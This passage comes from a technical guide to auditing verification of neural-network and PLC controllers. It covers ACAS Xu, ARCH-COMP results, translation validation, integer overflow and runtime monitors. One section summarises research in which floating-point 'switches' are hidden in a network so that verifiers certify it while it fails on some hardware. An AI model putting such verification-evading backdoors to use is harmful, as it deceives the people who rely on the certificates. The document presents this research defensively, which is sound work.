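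The auditor should also check which plant the certificate describes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a stability benchmark for a small quadrotor that replaces the equations of motion with a second network trained to approximate them. This suits tools that handle only ReLU networks, but a proof about the approximation does not apply to the aircraft until someone bounds the difference between the two.

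### Two questions about one collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the advisories in a table of more than two gigabytes, then explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It takes the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and gives a score to "clear of conflict" and to weak and strong turns in each direction. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

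In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked whether individual networks give acceptable scores, and proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. Their solver extends the simplex method for linear problems. It lets a ReLU unit's input and output disagree temporarily, repairs them later, and splits into cases only when a unit has needed five repairs. This usually avoided most of the splitting. One property took about 1.5 million splits across all the networks, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations for a single network with its 300 ReLU units.

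The researchers tested ten properties, each on between one and 45 networks, for a total of 171 checks. The solver proved 130, found violations in 36 and timed out on five. Of the violations, 35 concerned a single property, and the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The other was a real discrepancy from the original table, which they planned to fix by retraining. The solver used floating-point arithmetic, so its proofs weren't strictly guaranteed to be correct.

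The aircraft can still collide even if these properties hold. One property requires that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and approaching. The speeds in its definition add up to at least 1,940 feet per second, so the two aircraft would meet in less than a second, before the next advisory. If they are at the same altitude, a turn at that point comes too late. Proving the property was still useful, because a violation would have revealed an obvious defect.

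Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether aircraft that follow the advisories can come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They made the plant as favourable as possible. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft turns immediately as advised. Their method works backwards:

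1. Divide all near-collisions into small sets by position, speed and heading.
2. Compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those states to a grid, run the networks on the grid points, and keep only the states where they would have given the required advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

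A coarse grid produced 1,267,200 sets to check, and the search usually found a near-collision within a minute. The researchers replayed such encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory flipped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as an input angle jumped from −π to π.

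| | Katz and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | single advisories | whole encounters, checked once a second |
| Plant | none | two idealised aircraft |
| Proved | 130 of 171 checks | no near-collisions at 1,000–1,200 feet per second, with rounded inputs |
| Found | 36 violations | near-collisions with the original networks |

The safety proof in the last column took about 32 minutes and holds only for the system with rounding. Engineers could rely on it only if they also installed the rounding step on the aircraft. The original networks allowed a near-collision at 964 feet per second, just below that speed range.

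Random simulation would probably have missed that case. When vertical separation was shrinking, as here, batches of 1.5 million random encounters contained an average of 0.07 near-collisions. In 150 million such encounters, no near-collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

### What the tools could handle in 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests tools on neural controllers combined with plants. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe. The plants have between 2 and 12 state variables, no network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the longest time horizon is 40 seconds. A selection shows where the limits are:

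| Benchmark | Plant variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Horizon (control steps) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s (50) | verified by all four tools |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s (50) | verified by three |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s (50) | verified by two, undecided by one |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | verified by two |
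| Pole on a cart | 4 | not stated | 10 s (500) | verified by one, for fewer initial states |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s (40) | unsolved |

Factors besides the number of plant variables contribute to the failures. For the pole on a cart, the network acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool must combine its bounds 500 times. Only the tool CORA succeeded, after shrinking the initial range of each of the four variables to 40 percent, which left about 2.6 percent of the original volume. In the docking task, a spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. Simulated runs looked stable while CORA's computed set grew rapidly, as in the water-level example.

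Results for the quadrotor depended heavily on the method. CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the initial states into 1,024 boxes and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after six initial ranges were shrunk to a hundredth of their width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. If an audit report omits the initial set, a "verified" result could therefore cover only a tiny fraction of the states the reader assumes it does.

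Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can make it easier to check. In the navigation task, CORA took about two seconds for a controller trained this way and 412 seconds for a conventionally trained one. These methods are useful even when a full proof is out of reach, because they can find real violations. Three of the tools produced runs in which the airplane controller left its permitted range.

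Small differences in the model can change the verification result. Three tools verified a pendulum controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, can only model a network that reacts continuously, and the same controller fails under that assumption. In an aircraft benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations, but the tools fixed the choice in advance. With an initial climb rate of −22.5, the controller was safe if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration and unsafe if the pilot always chose the worst.

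The tools solved essentially the same cases as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. This suggests slow progress on the hardest cases, but the sample is small, with only four tools and 12 unchanged benchmarks.

### Recurrent policies and probabilistic guarantees

All of these benchmarks use networks without memory. For a recurrent policy, the tool must also bound the memory vector, and a box around all possible vectors includes many that no real run produces. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called RNN-ProVe, which estimates how often the policy would misbehave instead of proving that it never does:

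1. Record the environment states and memory vectors that occur during training.
2. Train a classifier to judge whether a memory vector is feasible in a given environment state.
3. For a state of interest, draw random memory vectors and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each one with the current observation, and report the share that leads to an undesired action.

By the theorem, the estimate is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin ε is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty of that measurement, and the sampling error. The last two terms each require ln(2/*d*)/(2*e*²) samples to be at most *e* with failure probability *d*. With a measured classifier error of 1 percent, about 10,400 samples for each of these two terms give a total margin of 5 percentage points at 99.9 percent confidence.

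In a small navigation task with four memory units, RNN-ProVe estimated a violation rate of 1.42 percent in under 0.03 seconds. An exact method took over three minutes to compute a rate of 1.44 percent. Random sampling without the classifier gave 23.87 percent, so most of those violations came from memory vectors that the policy never produces. On a larger grid with 12 memory units, the exact method timed out after 45 minutes, while RNN-ProVe estimated 0.79 percent with a margin of 2.61 percentage points. The largest policies tested had 32 units.

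The proof adds a margin of only 1.64 percent on the larger grid, which is probably too small. That figure is the classifier's error rate in validation, and the classifier accepted about 127,000 of a million random vectors. If it was wrong equally often on the random vectors, up to 16,400 of the accepted ones could be infeasible, or 13 percent. The share also weights every feasible vector equally, so it isn't the probability of a violation in operation, where some memories occur far more often than others.

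Marzari and Marchesini argue that automaton extraction, particularly the method of Carr and colleagues, works only for small networks because the computation needed to divide up the memory grows exponentially with the memory's size. However, a policy may use very few of the possible memory codes. Nine memory states were enough in Carr and colleagues' large navigation task. RNN-ProVe has so far handled only discrete environments, and its developers acknowledge that enumeration may be better for small problems and that rare violations require very many samples. The formula gives about 2.6 trillion samples for a sampling error of one in a million at 99 percent confidence.

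Extraction also lets a model checker test requirements about whole runs, while RNN-ProVe checks one action at a time. The tank network, for example, opens the inlet on the fifth high reading in a row. If training never included four such readings in succession, the classifier would have no examples of the memory that triggers the fault and might reject that memory as infeasible. RNN-ProVe could then report no violations, whereas conformance tests that allow for seven states would find the fault.

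## Checking that the model matches the deployed controller

Model checkers search a state machine or a scan loop, and most network verifiers bound a function of real numbers. The device runs compiled code with fixed-width integers, a clock and a converter. A verdict can therefore be wrong about the device in two ways. In a translation error, the model doesn't match the program text, for example because the translator dropped a timer. In a deployment error, the program behaves differently on the device than its text suggests, because of the compilers, the arithmetic, the clock or the inputs. An auditor should check for the two separately, since fixing the translator doesn't help if the board's integers are too small.

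### A reference that runs ladder diagrams

To find a translation error, an auditor needs a second description of what the program does. *K-ESBMC* presents one for ladder diagrams. It defines rules for contacts, coils, timers and counters in K, a framework that generates both an interpreter and a prover from one set of rules. The interpreter runs a diagram scan by scan and records every variable.

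The reference could also contain mistakes, so the developers compared it with the C code for timers and counters in MATIEC, the compiler that OpenPLC uses. They fed the same inputs to both versions of three timers and two counters and compared the outputs after every scan. Early versions of K-ESBMC's timers fired one scan too soon because they counted the scan in which the input switched on as elapsed time. An early up-counter also ran past its preset. After the corrections, all five blocks matched on every scan, but the test runs were short and showed each block's typical behaviour, so they don't prove that the two versions always match. For contacts and coils, the prover established seven properties for all input values, such as that a set coil keeps its value when no power reaches it.

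The developers then used K-ESBMC to test the translator of ESBMC, the checker behind ESBMC-PLC, on 13 public ladder programs. They wrote new software to read the diagrams, so that a mistake in ESBMC's parser couldn't affect both sides. For a program with *k* on-off inputs, K-ESBMC ran through all 2ᵏ input combinations three times, or through a sample of 48 if there were more. The verdicts agreed on 10 of the 13 programs. All three disagreements involved timers:

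| Program | ESBMC | K-ESBMC | What ESBMC's translator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairwell light | safe | unsafe | skipped the timer |
| Traffic light | unsafe | safe | let the timers' outputs take any value |
| Traffic light, variant labelled unsafe | unsafe | safe | let the timers' outputs take any value |

#### A skipped timer

K-ESBMC checked the stairwell light program against the earlier, naive requirement that the light is on only while the motion sensor or the manual switch is on. It found that the program violates this requirement, because the timer keeps the light on after the sensor turns off. OpenPLC's timer code behaves the same way.

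ESBMC's translator warned that it didn't model the timer, and it left out that path. As a result, the light never came on in the model, so the requirement held vacuously and the checker reported success. The requirement may be a poor one for a stairwell, but the program does violate it, and the same omission could hide a motor that keeps running after a guard opens. An auditor could have found the problem by using the same checker to test whether the light can ever come on.

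#### An unconstrained timer

The traffic light uses a chain of four timers, each starting the next phase. Because the translator let the timers' outputs take any value, ESBMC found a "violation" that a real chain of timers can't produce, in which all four phases were active in the same scan.

The researchers reproduced the problem with a program in which a button starts a timer and the timer switches on a light. The timer resets as soon as someone releases the button, so the light is never on unless the button is pressed. ESBMC reported a violation. K-ESBMC, OpenPLC's timer code, the checker CBMC on MATIEC's C, and NuSMV found none, and NuSMV's result covers runs of any length. These four results aren't fully independent, because two of them use MATIEC's timers directly and the researchers had corrected K-ESBMC's timers to match MATIEC's.

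The suite labels the third program unsafe, but K-ESBMC found no violation, and the paper doesn't fully explain why. According to *K-ESBMC*, the traffic light gets stuck in its north–south phase, which may prevent the intended fault from ever showing. NuSMV confirmed that the traffic light is safe, but there is no separate result for the unsafe variant. An auditor should find the planted fault in the diagram before accepting that it can't occur.

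Leaving a timer unconstrained in the model is much less harmful than skipping it. An unconstrained timer makes the model an over-approximation, so the checker may report a counterexample that fails to reproduce when replayed on the controller. Skipping the timer removes real behaviour from the model, so the check can pass even when the controller violates the specification, and a pass gives no counterexample to replay that could reveal the mistake.

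#### Comparing variables instead of verdicts

K-ESBMC's developers also planted 60 single errors in two of the programs, for example by inverting a contact or replacing an on-delay timer with an off-delay timer. Of these, 40 changed the recorded variables, but only 11 changed the verdict on any of the programs' own requirements. In a second experiment, they wrote 15 small programs with requirements designed to check each construct. In these programs, 73 of 87 errors changed the variables and 32 changed a verdict.

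Two tools can agree on every verdict even if one of them mistranslates the program. Comparing all variables after every scan is a much stricter test, and it takes little extra work once both tools can run the same inputs.

It still covers only the inputs that someone chose. K-ESBMC's runs repeat the input combinations in the same order each time, so they can miss a fault that appears only in a different order or when an input stays on for a long time. The experiment doesn't measure how often the runs miss such faults, because it counts an error as changing behaviour only if the change appears in K-ESBMC's own run.

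### Validating each translation

Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues introduced in 1998, checks each output of a translator instead of proving the translator correct. It suits PLC programs because a scan usually contains no loops, so a solver can compare all possible scans at once. For the tank, the question would be:

*Is there a reading from 0 to 1023, and an earlier state of the inlet, for which the model and the generated C end the scan with a different `percent`, `alarm` or `inlet`?*

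If the answer is no, the two agree after every scan of every run, provided they start in the same state. This holds because the tank program keeps only the inlet value from one scan to the next.

In ESBMC-PLC, Dantas and colleagues use a solver to compare their scan loop with the C code that MATIEC generates. They run each query a second time with one output of the C code inverted, and the solver has to find the difference. This second run catches badly written queries that would show agreement between any two programs.

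The solver found no difference for 210 of the 229 benchmark programs. It found a difference for 13, all with the same cause. User-written function blocks can have an enable input. When this input is off, MATIEC skips the block and its outputs keep their old values, but ESBMC-PLC ignored the input and ran the block. The remaining six programs were not compared because the translator rejected five and the C code for the other didn't build. The query could run on 104 of the 115 GitHub programs that the translator accepted, and it found no differences.

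The queries cover every input, but only for one scan in which the timers and counters start from their initial internal state. They would miss an error that appears only when a timer has already been running. K-ESBMC covers many scans but few input sequences, so it makes sense to use both.

Both methods also rely on MATIEC, so they would miss an error that MATIEC shares with the translator. For example, MATIEC and ESBMC-PLC both stop an up-counter at its preset, whereas the IEC standard lets it keep counting to a limit the manufacturer chooses. A proof that the count never exceeds 10 could therefore be right for OpenPLC but wrong for a PLC that follows the standard.

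ESBMC-PLC's developers list 17 defects they found in the translator while building the tool. Six of them, including the skipped timer, could have made the tool pass an unsafe program. The tool now handles these cases correctly or refuses them. In another of the 17, the translator treated `INT` as a 32-bit type, which would have hidden the overflow in the tank program. No single method found most of the defects. Translation validation exposed the `INT` defect, a comparison with K-ESBMC and OpenPLC exposed the skipped timer, and reading the translator's code exposed several others.

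### The tank program on a 16-bit board

ESBMC-PLC's runs treat C's `int` as 32 bits wide. It is 16 bits wide on the Arduino Uno and similar boards, where the tank program fails even if every translation is correct.

If the program declares its integers as `INT` and runs on an Uno, the board multiplies `adc` by 100 in 16 bits, which hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. If the product is larger, the board keeps only the lowest 16 bits, so the stored value differs from the true one by a multiple of 65,536. A reading of 898 gives 89,800, which becomes 89,800 − 65,536 = 24,264. The program then divides by 1023 and gets 23 percent instead of 87.

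| `adc` | True product | Stored product | True percentage | Percentage on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 327 | 32,700 | 32,700 | 31 | 31 |
| 328 | 32,800 | −32,736 | 32 | −32 |
| 819 | 81,900 | 16,364 | 80 | 15 |
| 898 | 89,800 | 24,264 | 87 | 23 |
| 983 | 98,300 | 32,764 | 96 | 32 |
| 1023 | 102,300 | −28,772 | 100 | −28 |

With 16-bit integers, the result can never exceed 32 percent, so the inlet opens in the first scan and never closes, and the alarm never sounds.

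In the ESBMC-Arduino study, Dantas and colleagues checked the alarm part of this program with both 16-bit and 32-bit integers. The checker proved the alarm correct with 32-bit integers but found a counterexample with 16-bit integers, the reading 898. The same source code works on an Arduino Due, which has 32-bit integers.

A quick bench test could easily miss this, because the Uno correctly keeps the inlet open and the alarm off for any reading up to 624. A simulation on a desktop computer would pass for all 1,024 readings.

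A signed product that overflows may not wrap, because the C standard doesn't define what happens and compilers may assume that overflow never occurs. The fault could therefore look different after a compiler update or with different optimisation settings. An auditor should require a proof that no overflow occurs instead of trying to predict its effect.

The simplest repair is to declare the variables as `DINT`, which has 32 bits. Another is to compare the raw reading with 819. Replacing `adc * 100 / 1023` with `adc * 25 / 256` also avoids the overflow, since 1023 × 25 is only 25,575, but a reading of 819 then gives 79 percent and the alarm comes on one step too late. So a repaired program needs the full check again, not just the overflow check.

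### Which inputs the device can receive

With a 10-bit converter and 16-bit integers, multiplying a reading by an integer greater than 32 can overflow. Such arithmetic seems rare in public code. Dantas and colleagues found no multiplication by a constant of three or more digits in 341 Structured Text programs. Those programs include little analogue process control, where scaling is probably more common.

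A checker that uses the right integer width still needs the right inputs. As mentioned earlier, input ranges removed 54 alarms when the researchers checked 123 programs for 16-bit overflow. These are the full results, first with arbitrary inputs and then with integer inputs limited to 0–1023:

| Inputs | Safe | Unknown | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 32 | 37 | 54 |
| 0–1023 | 32 | 91 | 0 |

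All 54 alarms concerned subtractions such as `IN1 - 5`, which overflow only if the input is close to the lowest possible value. The same programs failed with 32-bit integers, so the word width wasn't the cause. The first check flagged programs that couldn't overflow under the researchers' assumptions about the inputs. The researchers call it "unsound in practice", but it was sound in the usual sense because it never passed a program that could overflow.

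The input ranges removed the alarms without proving the programs safe. The results for all 54 became "unknown" because *k*-induction couldn't complete the proofs for their function blocks. The 32 earlier proofs remained valid, but there were no new ones. CBMC also found the overflow in the generated C of all 54 programs. It no longer found the overflow after the researchers added the range by hand, but that search was bounded.

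Some of the 54 alarms may also have been real. The study treated every integer input as a reading from a 10-bit converter, but the flagged subtractions are inside function blocks, whose inputs can come from other parts of the program. In their later evaluation of ESBMC-PLC, Dantas and colleagues left such inputs unconstrained and counted seven programs that compute `IN1 - 5` as having an overflow. An auditor can determine whether a given program can overflow by tracing what it connects to `IN1`.

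A counterexample from ESBMC-Arduino can be physically impossible even when all its inputs are possible, although the tool's paper claims otherwise. The method replaces the outputs of blocks that use complicated floating-point arithmetic, such as PID controllers, with arbitrary values. Suppose such a block always opens a drain when the level is high. The checker may choose "drain closed" for a realistic high reading and report an overflow that the real block prevents. The auditor therefore has to replay the run with the real block.

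Nobody in the study has yet run these programs on physical boards. The study's guarantee depends on a correct description of the board's integer width and input ranges.

#### Clocks

The device's timing can also differ from the model's. The ESBMC-PLC study proved that a timer responds within 50 milliseconds if every scan takes 10 milliseconds. It also reported that MATIEC's compiled timer took 80 milliseconds to respond when run with a single 40-millisecond scan.

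OpenPLC adds the configured scan time to its clock after every scan, regardless of how long the scan took. The stairwell light's timer runs for about 1,000 scans, which should take 20 seconds. If each scan takes 25 milliseconds instead of 20, the light stays on for 25 seconds. Every variable on the device would still match the model, so the auditor would have to measure the time externally.

### Networks in finite precision

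A verified network can also behave differently on the device. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found small input changes that altered a trained network's answer, although a verifier had claimed that none would. They also constructed networks for which another verifier gave wrong results. In both cases, the verifier had not accounted correctly for floating-point rounding.

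Even a verifier that rounds carefully only guarantees bounds on the network in exact arithmetic, and the device computes something slightly different. For example, a 32-bit floating-point number can't represent 16,777,217, so a device using 32-bit numbers rounds 16,777,216 + 1 to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. With 64-bit numbers, or if the subtraction comes before the addition, the result is 1.

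Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like this as hidden switches. They added them to a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that it worked normally in some computing environments and gave wrong answers in others. Its accuracy was 98.11 percent in the first case and 0.11 percent in the second. The researchers then tested whether ten configurations of eight verifiers would notice:

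| What activates the switch | Configurations that noticed | Environments that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Different precision | 0 of 10 | whichever precision the attacker chose |
| Order of additions, easy version | 10 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

The order of additions can change for trivial reasons. On the same graphics processor with the same software, the network with the easy version failed when it processed one image at a time and worked when it processed ten at a time.

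These networks were built to deceive, so the results don't show how often ordinary controllers are affected. For a controller from a trusted source, rounding will probably matter only when an output is very close to a threshold. A network from an unknown source could contain such a switch, and most of the verifiers would miss the harder versions.

Ordinary functions can also lose properties that a proof depends on when they are computed in floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign never falls as *x* rises in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. The paper examines whether software verifiers can check the network's code directly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) tries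 to include the device's arithmetic in the proof.

#### Fixing the order or leaving a margin

For a deterministic device, Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are reliable if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the device. Matching these is hard on a graphics processor but realistic on a small microcontroller that executes one operation at a time. The auditor should then check that the compiler options don't let the compiler reorder floating-point operations.

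If the order of the additions is unknown, the auditor can require a margin for rounding error. A classical result shows that rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes the sum of *n* numbers by at most about (*n* − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For 64 numbers whose absolute values sum to 10, this is about 0.00004. Similar bounds for the multiplications and later layers give a limit for the whole network. Suppose the inlet closes when the network's second output is below 0.5. If a verifier proves that this output is at most 0.49 for every high reading, and the total rounding error is below 0.01, the inlet also closes on the device.

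This would expose the hidden switch. In 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, the absolute values add up to about 33.6 million, so the rounding error could be about 4. The margin would have to exceed the difference between the two results, so the proof would fail.

#### Quantised networks

Engineers often quantise a network to save memory and time, replacing its floating-point numbers with small integers, typically of 8 bits. The quantised network is a different function, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to it.

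The water-level controller from the previous section, for example, computes the correction *u* = −*x*/2 for a deviation of *x* centimetres, so the deviation halves at every step. Suppose the quantised version can only give corrections in multiples of 0.2 cm. At a deviation of 0.15 cm, the exact correction of −0.075 cm rounds to 0 and the level stays where it is, so the proof that the deviation shrinks to zero is no longer valid. But the safety proof that the level stays within 1 cm still applies, because it only needs the bound *u* = −*x*/2 ± 0.1, and rounding changes the correction by at most 0.1 cm.

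Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled integers, as a possible route to reliable verification because its rounding error has a known limit. Integer sums also don't depend on the order of additions unless they overflow, as the tank's percentage can. The product of two 8-bit values can be as large as 127 × 127 = 16,129, and three such products exceed the 16-bit limit. The auditor should check the width of the variable that holds the sum, and preferably verify the quantised network itself.

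### Testing and verifying what runs on the device

The auditor should start with the exact files that the engineers will install, including the compiled program, the runtime and the network's weights. The build settings give the integer width and the optimisation options, and the data sheets give the input ranges. With these, the work can proceed in this order:

1. **Compare the model with the program.** Use translation validation or an independent interpreter, and compare all variables after every scan. Plant an error to confirm that the comparison can detect one.
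2. **Run the model and the device on the same inputs.** For the tank, the auditor can try all 1,024 readings with the inlet previously open and previously closed. This takes two scans per case, or about 82 seconds with 20-millisecond scans.
3. **Replay every counterexample on the device.** The steps for sorting counterexamples, described earlier, apply here too.
4. **Check the generated C with the board's settings.** The checker needs the board's integer width and the documented input ranges. Proofs may be out of reach, as they mostly were for MATIEC's C, but the search can still find faults such as the tank's overflow.
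5. **Examine the compilation from C to machine code.** Engineers can use a compiler with a correctness proof, such as Xavier Leroy's CompCert, or apply translation validation to the compiler's output.

Exhaustive tests like the one in step 2 are impossible for larger programs, so the auditor should include values just below, at and above each threshold, inputs that make intermediate products largest, and inputs that stay on longer than the longest timer. Conformance test suites, introduced earlier for trained policies, can supply the input sequences systematically.

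If the auditor writes readings directly into the program's memory, the test skips the converter and the wiring. If a voltage source supplies the readings instead, electrical noise may turn an intended 819 into 818, so the device should record the reading that the program actually used, and the auditor should run the model on that value.

For a neural network, the test should compare the raw outputs as well as the chosen actions. If an output is 0.51 on the device and 0.90 in the training software, both may choose the same action for that input but different actions for a slightly different one. The test should also start from the raw sensor readings. If the training software divided them by 1023 and the device doesn't, a test that begins after the scaling step will pass even though the installed controller receives inputs about a thousand times too large.

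A compiler with a correctness proof wouldn't have protected the tank, because the integer overflow is already in the C program when `int` has 16 bits, and a correct compiler doesn't have to remove it. A proof about the C program also doesn't cover compiler bugs or a variable connected to the wrong pin. If nobody can verify the machine code, tests and replays on the board are the only evidence about compilation and the pin connections.

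## Keeping the verdict valid in operation

A verdict about the model stays valid for the running controller as long as the model allows every step the controller takes and the assumptions about the inputs and the plant remain true. The checker has then already covered the actual run, so the run satisfies the specification. Tests before installation can't show that these conditions will still hold five years later, for example after a technician has replaced the sensor or the valve has started to stick.

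A runtime monitor is a small program that tests these conditions while the plant operates by comparing each new step with the model or the specification. If the step doesn't fit, the monitor raises an alarm or switches to a simpler controller.

### A monitor for the tank

The tank's three-state table determines which outputs are correct after each reading, so a monitor can check every scan against it:

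```
IF adc >= 819 THEN
    ok := alarm AND NOT inlet;
ELSIF adc <= 624 THEN
    ok := inlet AND NOT alarm;
ELSE
    ok := (inlet = last_inlet) AND NOT alarm;
END_IF;
last_inlet := inlet;
```

The variable `last_inlet` starts as `FALSE`, like the inlet itself. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) describes the general method of running a reference model beside the system on the same inputs. If this code runs after the program's last line but before the PLC writes its outputs, it can replace a wrong command in the same scan, for example by closing the inlet and turning on the alarm. In that case, `last_inlet` should store the corrected command.

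Whether a monitor catches the overflow depends on which variable it tests. On the 16-bit board, the overflow turns a reading of 898 into 23 percent, and the program opens the inlet. A monitor that tests `percent >= 80` would compare 23 with 80 and accept the open inlet, as would one that recalculated the percentage in 16 bits. The monitor above compares 898 with 819, which needs no multiplication, so it rejects the open inlet.

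A monitor should therefore share as little arithmetic and as few sensors as possible with the controller. It should use raw inputs and thresholds that someone worked out separately. If the level sensor sticks at 300, both the controller and this monitor will treat the tank as nearly empty, and only a second device, such as a float switch near the top, can reveal the problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains more generally that copies of a component remain vulnerable to the same design faults, while different algorithms or sensors have fewer faults in common.

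### Deriving a monitor from a proof

Writing a monitor by hand is manageable for three states, but with continuous quantities it's easy to get a condition slightly wrong. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a theorem prover to derive the monitor from a model that they have already proved safe. Their example is also a water tank, but the model includes the water. The level is *x*, the maximum is *m*, and the controller sets the net inflow *f*, which is negative when the tank drains. The controller runs again after at most ε seconds. The method works as follows:

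1. Prove the model safe. In each cycle, the model's controller may choose any *f* from −1 to (*m* − *x*)/ε. The level then changes at the rate *f* for at most ε seconds. The proof shows that the level always stays between 0 and *m*.
2. Ask whether one cycle of the model can lead from the previous measurement to the current one.
3. Let the prover turn this question into plain arithmetic. It solves the differential equation for the level and eliminates the quantities that nobody measures.
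4. Insert the measured values into the resulting formula in every cycle.
5. If the formula is false, switch to a fallback action with its own safety proof.

If *x* is the previous level and *x*⁺, *f*⁺ and *t*⁺ are the new level, the flow and the elapsed time, the formula is

−1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε ∧ *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ ∧ *x* ≥ 0 ∧ *x*⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9 litres and ε is 2 seconds. The flow can then be at most 0.5 litres per second, so a command of 0.8 fails the first condition. A command of 0.4 passes, and two seconds later the level should be 9.8 litres. If the sensor measures 9.9, the second condition fails, perhaps because a valve leaks. The monitor detects this before the tank overflows, whereas a monitor that tested only *x* ≤ *m* would react only afterwards.

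Mitsch and Platzer divide the work among three monitors:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | at the start of a cycle | whether the last step fits the whole model, including the plant |
| Controller monitor | before a command reaches the actuators | whether the model's controller could have chosen this command |
| Prediction monitor | before a command reaches the actuators | whether the plant stays safe until the next cycle even if it deviates from the model by a stated amount |

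The prediction monitor is necessary because a deviation can do harm before the next measurement. In the example, a flow of 0.5 litres per second fills the tank to exactly 10 litres. If an unexpected 0.05 litres per second also flows in, the level reaches 10.1 litres before the model monitor runs again. A prediction monitor that allows for this disturbance lowers the limit on the flow to 0.45.

#### What the theorems guarantee

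If a run starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive measurements passes the model monitor, the system was safe at every measurement. If the prediction monitor also accepts the current command, the system stays safe continuously until the next cycle.

The first guarantee requires that the proof of the model is correct and that every relevant variable is measured. The second also requires that checks are at most ε seconds apart and that the real plant deviates from the model by no more than the stated bound. Without such a bound, the monitors still detect deviations at the next measurement, but the fallback is not guaranteed to start in time. Both guarantees cover only the current run.

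Real measurements almost never satisfy *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ exactly, so a practical model must allow for sensor error, clock drift and disturbances in the flow. The monitor raises false alarms if these allowances are too small, and the controller has to keep the level lower than necessary if they are too large. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to plants whose true state the sensors can't measure directly.

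Rounding could also make a monitor accept a step that it should reject. Mitsch and Platzer therefore represent each number by an interval that contains it. The comparison *x* ≤ *m* passes only if the upper bound of *x*'s interval is at most the lower bound of *m*'s interval.

### Late alarms and unseen behaviour

Mitsch and Platzer simulated their tank with a two-second control cycle. At 4 seconds, the controller issued an unsafe command, and the controller monitor rejected it before it took effect. From 12 to 14 seconds, slightly more water flowed in than the model allowed. The model monitor detected this only at 14 seconds, when it next ran. The disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe. The controller monitor alone would have missed the disturbance, because the command itself was acceptable.

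Some requirements themselves delay the detection of violations. If a pump must stop within three scans of a high-pressure signal, a monitor that checks only this requirement can't report a violation before the third scan. A monitor can never report a violation of a liveness property, such as "every alarm eventually ends", so the auditor has to replace "eventually" with a deadline.

A monitor also provides no evidence about situations that haven't occurred. The faulty tank network from earlier opens the inlet on the fifth high reading in a row. If the tank never produces five high readings in a row, the monitor can run for years without detecting the fault. Cohen and Peled note in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* that runtime verification is simpler than model checking but guarantees less, because it examines one run at a time.

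Even a perfectly programmed monitor can produce a wrong estimate. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft landing near ground vehicles. The monitor has only the vehicles' perceived positions, so perception errors can make its estimate of the collision risk wrong.

### Fallback controllers

An alarm is useful only if it triggers a sensible response. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches between an unverified high-performance controller and a simple, trusted one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the original purpose was to test new controllers safely and to update controllers during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for learned controllers, to limit their authority rather than to make them fully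 verifiable. ModelPlex monitors fit into this architecture, but they come with a proof and check the plant as well as the commands, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019).

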